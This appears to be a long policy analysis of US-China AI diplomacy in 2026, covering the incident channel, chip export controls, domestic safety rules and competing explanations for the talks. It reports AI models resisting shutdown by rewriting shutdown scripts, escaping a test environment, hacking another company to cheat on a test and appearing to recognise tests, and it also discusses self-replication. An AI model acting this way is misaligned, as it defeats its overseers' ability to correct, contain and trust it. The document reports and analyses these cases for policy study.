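A slow response could be harmful because copies of a model can make more copies. If the number doubled every six hours, an invented rate, one copy would become 16 after a day, 256 after two days and 4,096 after three. Real growth would probably be slower and might stop early, because advanced models need expensive chips. But a government that spends two days deciding which ministry should take the call has a much harder clean-up than one that answers in six hours.

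The channel would probably fail at the fifth step. To give a useful warning, American officials would have to tell Beijing that a complete copy of an advanced American model is running at a particular address in Shanghai. The US government tries hard to keep such models out of China's hands, so it would want the Chinese to delete the copy without looking at it. Chinese investigators would have good reason to keep it, both as evidence of a break-in and to learn from it. American officials might be tempted to say nothing and have an intelligence agency delete the copy remotely. That would be a second intrusion into a Chinese network, this time deliberate, and it could look like an attack if the Chinese discovered it.

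China might also notice the break-in before anyone called, and would then have to judge quickly whether it was an accident or an attack, which is the situation Xiao fears. The channel could help even with its present gaps, because Beijing could ask whether the agent was American, and Washington could reply that it was and that nobody had sent it. Beijing might not believe this, since a government that had launched a cyberattack would say the same thing.

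If a Chinese agent were instead loose on American servers, secrecy might be less of an obstacle. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and Beijing would reveal little by admitting that one had escaped. But the embarrassment would be greater. American officials already describe Chinese models as tools for cyberattacks, and Beijing would have to expect them to treat an accident as proof.

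The military understanding would matter in either case only if one side were considering serious retaliation. It would then require a person to take part in the decision, but it would not help that person find out what caused the break-in. The planned memorandum on military crisis communications might provide a second line of communication, if the two militaries agreed which line to use first.

Older agreements dealt with each of these gaps, so the governments had models to copy.

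| Not defined in 2026 | How an older agreement handled it |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A 1971 US-Soviet agreement covered accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war |
| Deadline | The 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other "immediately" |
| Staffing | The 1963 agreement on the Washington-Moscow hotline made each government keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader |
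| Duty to answer | The 2015 US-China agreement on cybercrime promised timely responses to requests for information and help |

The 1971 agreement went further and required the weapon's owner to make every effort to render it harmless. An equivalent rule for AI would require the country where the agent was built to help delete it, wherever it was.

The 2015 agreement gives reason not to expect too much from better wording. Barack Obama and Xi announced it during an earlier Xi state visit to Washington, also in September, and it included a hotline. The regular talks that supported it stopped after 2017. The two countries have also had trouble with emergency calls in other fields. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China refused.

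So the September agreement is at the second of the four levels, and in it the two governments promise to reach the third. They would reach it when one government used the channel to tell the other something it didn't know. Neither government has reported doing so. They could easily find out who answers by making a test call about an invented incident.

### Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December, for the fourth time this year, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies. Trump is hosting the summit at his golf club in Doral, near Miami.

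Trade will probably dominate. Reuters expected the presidents to decide there on planned tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of each country's imports from the other, and on the future of the trade truce, which expires in January. Its preview, in the AsiaOne report, doesn't mention AI. The presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a relationship of "constructive strategic stability". The plan could name contact points for the incident channel or set a date for the next AI session without requiring a new concession from either country.

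Bessent said he was approaching the Miami meeting with "a very realistic point of view". He wanted to reduce American dependence on China without cutting economic ties.

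## Chip controls, the race to build, and safety rules at home

Chips are the best place to look for restraint that has a high economic cost. American companies lose billions of dollars in sales when Washington keeps advanced chips from China, and Chinese companies need those chips to train frontier models. If concern about losing control of AI had changed what the two governments were willing to trade, the export rules would probably show it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has changed those rules many times since October 2022.

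### The reasons Washington gave

| Date | Change | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on the fastest AI chips and on chipmaking tools | Chinese weapons, military planning and human rights abuses |
| October 2023 | Limits extended to slower chips designed for China | Frontier models with military uses |
| January 2025 | Licensing tiers for the whole world, and a control on model weights | Keeping advanced AI from malicious actors |
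| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20 chip | Possible use in a Chinese supercomputer |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed, with 15 percent of revenue for the government | Chinese dependence on American technology, and rare earths |
| January 2026 | Sales of the stronger H200 allowed case by case | Strengthening American technology |
| May 2026 | Licences confirmed for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad | Clearing up doubt about a 2023 rule |
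| November 2026 | Limits extended to rented computing power | Stopping companies from getting round the rules |

Loss of control is not among these reasons, and officials did not publicly link any of the changes to the AI talks. A month before the first rule, Jake Sullivan said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. *All In*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, describes BIS as concerned in 2023 about frontier models that could serve the Chinese military.

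The January 2025 rule came closest to a safety measure. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a note by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule offered the best American models and chips to buyers who accepted "safety and security mitigations". China could not qualify on any terms, so the offer gave Beijing no reason to make its own AI safer. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

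### Chips for rare earths

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits. When the administration began requiring licences for it in April 2025, the company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion. Three months later the administration let sales resume. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". He also said the H20 was part of a deal over magnets. Bessent called the restriction a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks.

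The magnets contain rare earths, metals used in cars, missiles and many other products. China refines most of the world's supply and had begun requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs. American manufacturers soon ran short.

In Geneva in 2024, American officials said that technology protection was not up for negotiation, and Washington rejected the trade that Singer calls "chips for safety". A year later it did negotiate over its controls, trading chips for rare earths that American factories urgently needed. Washington did not consider Chinese safety measures as urgent.

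Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China is harder to reconcile with fear of runaway AI. By the measure BIS uses, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Trump announced the decision on 8 December 2025, and the rule took effect on 15 January. The government gets a share of the sales through a 25 percent tariff, which applies because every shipment must first go to the United States for laboratory testing, according to the legal analysis *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

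Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (BIS (2026)). The BIS rule requires buyers to screen their customers, keep the chips out of military hands and disclose remote users from China and other listed countries. None of the published conditions covers how buyers test or supervise the models they train. A government worried that a Chinese lab might lose control of a model could easily have added, or at least requested, such a condition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned that the sales would help China develop better frontier models and that the new requirements were hard to audit and enforce.

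### Rented computing power

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting time on them in another country. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology described this as the "path of least resistance" for companies that could not import the hardware.

Washington began tightening chip controls again soon after the presidents agreed in May to talk about AI. On 31 May, BIS confirmed that selling advanced chips to a subsidiary of a company headquartered in China requires a licence, even if the subsidiary is in another country (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The rule on renting took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

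Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H200s, whereas developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so splitting the work between them doesn't avoid the limit. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

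BIS wrote in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (BIS (2026)). Bessent's Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, was therefore also tightening the chip controls. The release gives national security and circumvention as the reasons and does not mention AI safety or the talks. Domestic politics probably mattered too. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics, and Morrison Foerster noted that people expected Congress to scrutinize the administration's record on chips.

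The same rule formally repealed most of the January 2025 rule, including the control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Washington had never enforced the weights control, so repealing it changed little in practice. But a government mainly worried about models escaping, or reaching the non-state actors Bessent warned of, might have tried to fix the control instead.

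The rented-chip rule may slow Chinese AI more than any agreement has. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips. But the United States would be imposing this slowdown, which gives Beijing another reason to see safety talks as a way to hold China back.

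### What Beijing withheld

China has responded with its own export controls. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules.

China's largest response came in October 2025. On 29 September, BIS had extended its trade blacklists to any company at least half owned by companies already on them. *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, a commentary by the Chinese trade scholar Cui, recounts that China's commerce ministry issued several new announcements ten days later. These extended the rare earth controls to many foreign products containing Chinese material and required case-by-case review of export applications connected with advanced chips or with AI that might have military uses. The ministry cited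 national security, in terms very like those BIS used. Both governments' export rules now treated AI as something the other country might use for military purposes.

Both sides suspended these measures as part of the trade truce after Trump and Xi met in Busan. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the truce now runs until 10 January 2027. BigGo Finance reported that the rare earth dispute was still unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting.

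Beijing has also turned down chips that Washington was willing to sell. In July 2025, weeks after H20 sales resumed, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" that could track or disable the chip. Nvidia denied that any existed. According to press reports that summer and autumn, officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20 and later another Nvidia chip. Beijing gave up useful computing power, but it was protecting domestic chipmakers such as Huawei and reducing the dependence on American chips that Lutnick had openly hoped for.

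In making the accusation, the regulator pointed to proposals by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 had suggested mechanisms built into AI chips as one way for rivals to verify each other's promises. A government that sees location tracking as sabotage is unlikely to accept it as a way to verify safety promises.

### Calls to slow down

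Neither government has slowed, or offered to slow, its own AI development because of the common-threat message. On Trump's second day in office in 2025, the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. A month later the Chinese company Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI over three years.

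The models have improved quickly since. When researchers published the Remote Labor Index, a test of AI on freelance projects, in October 2025, the best model completed 2.5 percent of them. Within eight months, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored more than four times as high, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* (2026).

AI companies have made most of the proposals to slow down. The best-known earlier attempt, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that slowing down "would likely be a good thing" but that a pause would be very hard to enforce. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for "voluntary slowdowns" until the companies had agreed on shared safety standards. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With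 China* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column, quotes both statements and argues that the labs should tone down their warnings if they don't intend to act on them.

Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's reviewers called this "moving goalposts". Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and no company scored above C− for existential safety. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so its grades are probably somewhat strict. The changes to the pledges are easier to check because the companies publish their policies.

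Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion. The day before, critics published a statement about the risks the company was taking. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed it by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. Hendrycks directs the organisation that led the statement. The newsletter also describes new loss-of-control lawsuits against AI companies. In one, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a California court to block further development of the most advanced models.

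Beijing has shown little enthusiasm for American calls to slow down. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science and technology, told the Davos meeting in January 2025 that China would "not engage in reckless international competition", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. He argued for developing AI quickly and safely at once, comparing safety to a car's brakes, which let a driver accelerate with confidence.

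Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that by autumn 2026 Beijing was dismissing some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Xi had made the complaint more formally in July, when he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in the same speech that called for human control of AI. Chinese officials often use that phrase about export controls. Beijing's suspicion is understandable, since Chinese models are behind and an equal pause would keep American companies ahead.

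### American safety rules

On 21 May 2026, six days after leaving Beijing, Trump cancelled an executive order on AI safety hours before the signing ceremony. According to X-Risk Daily (2026), a news digest, he did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and the chief executives Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk intervened. The order would have set up voluntary tests before release and given the government up to 90 days for them. The order Trump signed in June also kept the reviews voluntary.

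The government still intervened when particular models worried officials. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), it directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities, and asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, and the restrictions on Fable 5 ended at about the same time.

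These delays cost the companies revenue, so they are the closest the United States has come to costly restraint. Washington imposed them without asking whether Beijing would do the same. But they were brief and applied to releases, so the companies could keep developing models. And the government's stated worry was what people might do with the models, the same concern that had brought the bank chiefs to the Treasury in April.

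Trump and AI companies signed a broader, voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September, four days after Xi left Washington. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before they have a standard to audit against.

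An audit of internal controls could find labs that let models run unsupervised as well as labs that fail to screen their customers. The accord may therefore address loss of control more directly than the summer's restrictions did, depending on its standards. Those standards will bind only companies that have agreed to them, and none of the announced terms depend on China.

Trump's remarks moved in the same direction, with reversals. He called AI risks a hoax in mid-September. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. By 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but "we oppose any form of robust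 regulation", Bloomberg reported.

The July incidents and the warnings from the companies' own staff may explain the change, as may the November midterm elections, which Trump's party lost. Either way, competition with Beijing still limited how far Trump would let domestic safety rules go, even after the new dialogue began.

### Chinese rules and what the tests found

China's leaders were publicly giving similar warnings. In June, Premier Li Qiang said at a conference in Dalian that humanity risked "losing control" of AI if governments delayed regulation, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable.

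China's binding rules mostly deal with dangers other than losing control of AI. One regulation bans AI "partners" for minors but encourages companion services in general, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January, gives AI developers no new duties.

In China, loss of control appears mainly in guidance. The standards committee TC260 set up a working group on AI safety and published a 90-page report on AI agents. The report identifies 11 threats, most of them near-term problems such as data leaks, but also recommends limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. In February, CAICT extended its safety tests to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Three months earlier, CAICT had ranked loss of control a medium-low priority. The third version of China's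 safety framework, published in September, warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", according to Thorbecke. It came out shortly before Xi flew to Washington, but the first two versions also appeared in September, in 2024 and 2025, so the timing may be unrelated to the visit.

The potentially most costly measure was a limit on foreign access to Chinese models. Officials led by the commerce ministry discussed it with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai from June. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026), the options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models in China.

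By late October the government had adopted new controls on AI exports, and Concordia AI concluded that they did not mean the end of open-weight models. The commerce ministry's leading role suggests that the government is worried about technology leaks, since the ministry does not handle safety testing. Open models also give China influence abroad. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes them as a way to spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries, and says Beijing may introduce tiered rules to balance this against security.

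Companies have gone somewhat further on their own. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and Moonshot restricted the use of its Kimi model for cyberattacks. In November, Z.ai staff and Concordia AI published a guide to managing the risks of open-weight models (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). But by Concordia AI's count, only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the previous year.

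Concordia AI also runs the most systematic tests of whether models are getting safer. Its monitoring platform began with a report on the third quarter of 2025 and covers 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It tracks four dangers: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control (*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*). The researchers run standard benchmarks and attack the models to test their safeguards. In their report on the first quarter of 2026, they found that safeguards against misuse had improved but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August they reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

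A more detailed test followed in November. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to examine its V4 Pro 0813 model but had no say over the findings, which appear in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The researchers tested the model through its public interface, with and without added guardrails, and compared it with its predecessor and three rival models.

- The model could help people to find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target alone.
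- It had limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly over long periods.
- Without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of relevant cases. With guardrails, the figure was 12 percent.
- When attackers adapted their methods to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails won back between 18 and 47 points, with the largest gain on biological risks.

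The shutdown figures may be a poor guide to how the model would behave in real use, because Concordia AI found that it often seemed to recognise the test as a test. The guardrails protect only people who use the model through a service that includes them. Anyone who downloads the open weights can run the model without them, so the 40 percent figure is more relevant for those users.

A plausible reason misuse safeguards improve faster is that a company can train a model to refuse a request for a nerve agent and add a filter in case it doesn't. When a model rewrites its own shutdown script, it is usually in the middle of a task the company wants it to do, so there is no bad request to refuse. Some victims of misuse, such as banks, also have lobbyists, and governments ask about misuse.

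Concern about AI therefore changed domestic policy more than it changed cooperation. Washington delayed the release of American models without an agreement with Beijing, and no agreement between the two has led either government to give up anything comparable. Acting alone was easier because officials didn't have to trust the other side or share secrets with it. But the strongest domestic measures responded to misuse, while those on loss of control were guidance or voluntary promises. Chinese law did not require DeepSeek to let outsiders publish how often its model resisted being shut down, and Washington did not ask it to.

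## Which concern moved the two governments

Washington and Beijing have both acted more firmly at home against misuse of AI than against loss of control. Their joint actions are harder to explain, because every meeting also served purposes unrelated to AI safety. There are five possible explanations: fear of losing control of AI, fear of misuse (above all cyberattacks), fear of a nuclear crisis, the trade truce together with the leaders' rapport, and domestic politics or prestige. More than one can be true of the same meeting, but each would lead us to expect different dates, wording and participants.

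### What each explanation predicts

If fear of losing control of AI moved the two governments, we would expect them to act after evidence that models disobey. The clearest evidence came on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked another company to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the Washington security think tank CNAS, stresses that no human directed the attack. We would also expect joint texts to mention oversight, escape or shutdown, and the agencies that test models to lead the talks or at least attend them.

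Fear of misuse should grow when a new model makes a dangerous skill available to more people, as Mythos did with hacking. Officials would then talk about terrorists, criminals and non-state actors. The departments in charge would be those whose systems the attackers might hit, such as a treasury that has to protect payment networks.

Fear of a nuclear crisis depends much less on progress in AI. In a 2021 position paper, about a year before ChatGPT came out, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Governments with this worry would write about weapons and warnings, and send diplomats and defence officials.

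If the trade truce and the leaders' rapport were the main cause, the two governments would raise AI around summits and tariff deadlines, regardless of developments in the models. Their wording would be friendly and vague, and economic ministries would lead. There was rapport, and Ng describes hand-holding and a brief hug in Shenzhen. But Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, points out that the trade mechanisms set up in May seem designed to exclude the hardest subjects, including AI.

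If domestic politics and prestige moved the two governments, they would take steps around elections, UN sessions and conferences at home, and each would write for its own audience. Liu thinks Trump wanted visible results before the November midterm elections, while Xi wanted time and recognition. Kimmel, drawing on a career as a US diplomat, adds in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that either side may want talks to fill out a thin list of summit results, to look like a responsible power, or to delay binding rules.

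Some of these predictions overlap. A treasury secretary leading the delegation fits both misuse and trade, and "human control" fits both runaway models and nuclear launches. Former officials also told the South China Morning Post that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That motive is compatible with almost any date, wording or delegation, so it can't help distinguish between the other motives.

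### Six episodes compared

| Episode | Timing | Agreed wording on AI | Who led | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A year after ChatGPT, on a date the British hosts chose | Misuse and "issues of control" | US commerce secretary; Chinese vice science minister | Loss of control and misuse for the hosts; prestige for China |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Six months after the presidents promised talks | None | White House and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | Loss of control and misuse for Washington; chips for Beijing |
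| Lima, November 2024 | After a year of negotiation, at Biden's last meeting with Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The presidents and their security and foreign policy staff | Nuclear crisis, with some prestige |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Five weeks after Mythos, on a date the Iran war had delayed | None in the main readouts | US Treasury; a Chinese vice premier | Misuse, then trade |
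| Incident channel, September 2026 | Two months after OpenAI's disclosure, during a trade round and a state visit | "Risks and benefits"; "incidents" | US Treasury; Vice Premier He Lifeng | Misuse and crisis prevention, with some loss of control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | At a scheduled summit, three days after new chip limits | None; each side reported a different point | The presidents, with Bessent explaining afterwards | Rapport and prestige; fear of military accidents if Bessent's account is right |

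The case that fear of losing control of AI played a part is strongest for the early meetings, where it may have influenced the organisers of Bletchley and the American delegation in Geneva. There is no good evidence that the Chinese officials at either meeting shared this fear, and it does not explain any episode by itself.

The most useful comparison is with the Busan meeting of October 2025, which isn't in the table. Trump and Xi had a trade truce and a friendly mood there, but the American account of the meeting didn't mention AI. When they met in Beijing less than seven months later, they again had a truce and a friendly mood, and this time they agreed to hold talks on AI. Between the two meetings, Anthropic had announced Mythos and American banks had become alarmed. So the truce and the rapport were not enough to put AI on the agenda, although there would have been no summit without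 them. This compares only two meetings, and other things had changed too, including how close Chinese models were to the frontier.

After the July accidents, Bessent's aims shifted from keeping models away from non-state actors to setting up a channel for incidents of any kind. This shift is the best evidence from timing that loss of control mattered. But Bessent didn't mention runaway models when he explained the channel. Lonergan quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency", as with any cross-border activity. Someone worried about misunderstandings between governments would say roughly the same.

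*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Bessent's team proposed the channel to He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York, and that US officials announced the plan before Trump and Xi's meeting. The channel therefore wasn't a product of the presidents' friendship either. Trade negotiators with no worries about AI would have had little reason to propose an emergency line.

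The loss-of-control explanation is hardest to reconcile with who led the delegations. No agency that tests models led either delegation in any of the six episodes. A treasury secretary's department has to deal with hackers in the payment system, but models that deceive their developers are someone else's responsibility.

On this evidence, fear of misuse was probably the main reason Washington resumed talks in 2026, and the trade truce largely determined when, where and with whom it talked. Fear of a nuclear accident best explains the Lima agreement. The desire for prestige explains much of what China signed in 2023 and 2024. Concern about loss of control probably broadened the scope of the talks in September 2026, and it is closer to Xi's language than to anything Trump has said in public. Analysts disagree about how much that contribution mattered.

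### The case that the fear mattered

Advocates can point to several events in September. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at what he considered reckless risks, and a senior safety researcher there put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman also slowed some work and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

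In the week of the summit, OpenAI called on governments to set up secure channels for sharing national security concerns about AI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the chief executive of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Altman attended the White House dinner for Xi on 24 September, and the two governments announced the incident channel on 25 September. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) had already credited concern about catastrophic risks to humanity with putting AI at the top of the leaders' agenda.

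Beijing had a self-interested reason to cooperate. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, so the party has an interest in knowing what American labs are doing about the risk. Chinese planning gives this argument some support. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026), a set of expert recommendations, notes that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

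The think tank also saw an opening for cooperation in the Chinese state television post that set conditions for the September talks. The post attacked Anthropic at length, but it also raised the idea of joint testing, and possibly joint regulation, of capabilities that could do serious harm. A government that thought the danger was imaginary would have little reason to offer that, even as a bargaining position.

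MIRI gives the longest list of Chinese statements, starting well before the trade truce or Mythos. In 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted to prevent AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that reckless competition among countries would end in a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI interprets these statements as showing a sustained wish to coordinate.

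The visitors from the Institute for Security and Technology returned from Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 with a similar impression. Kelly and colleagues were encouraged that a bipartisan congressional delegation, led by Senator Steve Daines, was going to the same two cities to prepare for the summit.

Sceptics have good answers to several of these points. Only one of the twelve entries in MIRI's memo, the Lima statement, records a commitment that Beijing made to Washington alone. Several others quote scholars, and most of the official ones call for global or UN rules, which Trump has refused. Ding's complaint about reckless competition could also have been about American chip controls.

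An expert from China told a meeting in Tokyo that some people in China were interested in human-level general AI but that the idea was not driving party policy, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*. The expert said the government was very concerned about AI's social, cultural and political effects. That domestic concern would lead to rules on chatbots and content, which are mostly what Beijing has written. Advocates could reply that officials who fear disorder can worry about an AI agent getting into a power grid without believing in superintelligence.

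The outcome in September is harder to dismiss. The governments delivered two of the five things the Center for American Progress had asked for, an emergency line and a set month for the next talks, and both would be just as useful against hackers. They did not deliver the three that would have shown a common fear of losing control: a definition of a genuine threat, a promise to publish research on keeping AI under control, and a presidential statement naming the danger.

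### The case that it was mostly talk

The headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report from the week before the summit, continues, "They each see the other as the problem." Thorbecke likewise writes that the American debate often treats China itself as the AI safety threat. If officials think this way, Washington and Beijing mean different things by "keeping AI under control." Bessent concludes that the United States must stay ahead, while the corresponding conclusion in Beijing is that American companies need restraining.

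Kimmel compares Beijing's suspicion of proposed limits on frontier AI to its stance on nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating while it is behind. If the comparison holds, Beijing would become interested in such limits only after it had caught up, when the models would be more dangerous.

Trump was even plainer two months before he rejected global AI rules in Shenzhen, when he told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins". Some Americans would resist an agreement even if Trump wanted one, and Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make their case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which is also why states find it hard to give up.

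Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both have also declared how valuable AI is for global competition.

Kimmel also collected rare evidence about what negotiators think is possible. Seven former US officials who had taken part in dialogues with China, and six people from private dialogues on AI safety, scored twelve possible topics from 1 to 5, both for importance and for the chance that official talks would make progress. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open source software. The private experts were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

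When Kimmel combined the two scores, the leading topics were weapons of mass destruction, controls on models with biological skills, non-state actors and nuclear risk. All of them concern misuse or nuclear crisis. The sample is tiny and drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts, and none of the former officials was Chinese. But the ranking is consistent with Xiao's view that misuse by non-state actors, above all cyberattacks, is the most promising subject from the Chinese side.

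The fear could still have been real, since rivals who distrust each other usually begin with talk even when they are frightened. Lonergan concedes that the September measures are not arms control, because they would not slow anyone's AI development and have no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan instead judges them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. By that standard, a channel for talks without any limits on AI is a reasonable first result.

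Sheehan goes further and argues that the governments shouldn't bargain over safety at all. Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would test and restrain its own models for its own reasons. Neither would wait for the other before taking precautions, and the dialogue would be a place to compare notes, as MacCarthy and Schonander explain. This is a serious reply to the sceptics, because a shared fear could change what each government does at home without leaving much trace in a joint text. So far, though, the domestic record doesn't support the advocates much, since the measures with real force were aimed at hacking.

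The suspicion of containment may also explain less than it did in 2024. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence, while they tried to build their own supply (AsiaOne). If so, Beijing had less to gain from turning AI talks into chip talks than it did in Geneva, and its continued interest in the talks needs another explanation. But Bessent had an obvious reason to play down China's appetite for American chips, and the limits on rented computing power still hurt China.

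### How scientists got a treaty in 1972

People who hope that experts can persuade rivals to show restraint often cite nuclear arms control as a precedent. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who work on AI risk, recommends *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), a study of how scientists and strategists created the ideas behind arms control. The post likens those scientists and strategists to the forum's own community. Adler calls such a group an epistemic community, meaning experts who share a theory of how something works and what ought to be done about it.

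The theory held, against common sense, that missile defences would not make a country safer. To use invented numbers, a country might feel safe only if 200 of its warheads would reach an attacker after a first strike. Without defences in the way, it needs 200 warheads that survive the strike. If the other side builds a shield that stops half of them, it needs 400, and it will build them because warheads cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. The side with the shield has then spent heavily, and 200 warheads would still get through. The shield also makes a crisis more dangerous, because its owner may be tempted to strike first and rely on it to stop the weakened retaliation.

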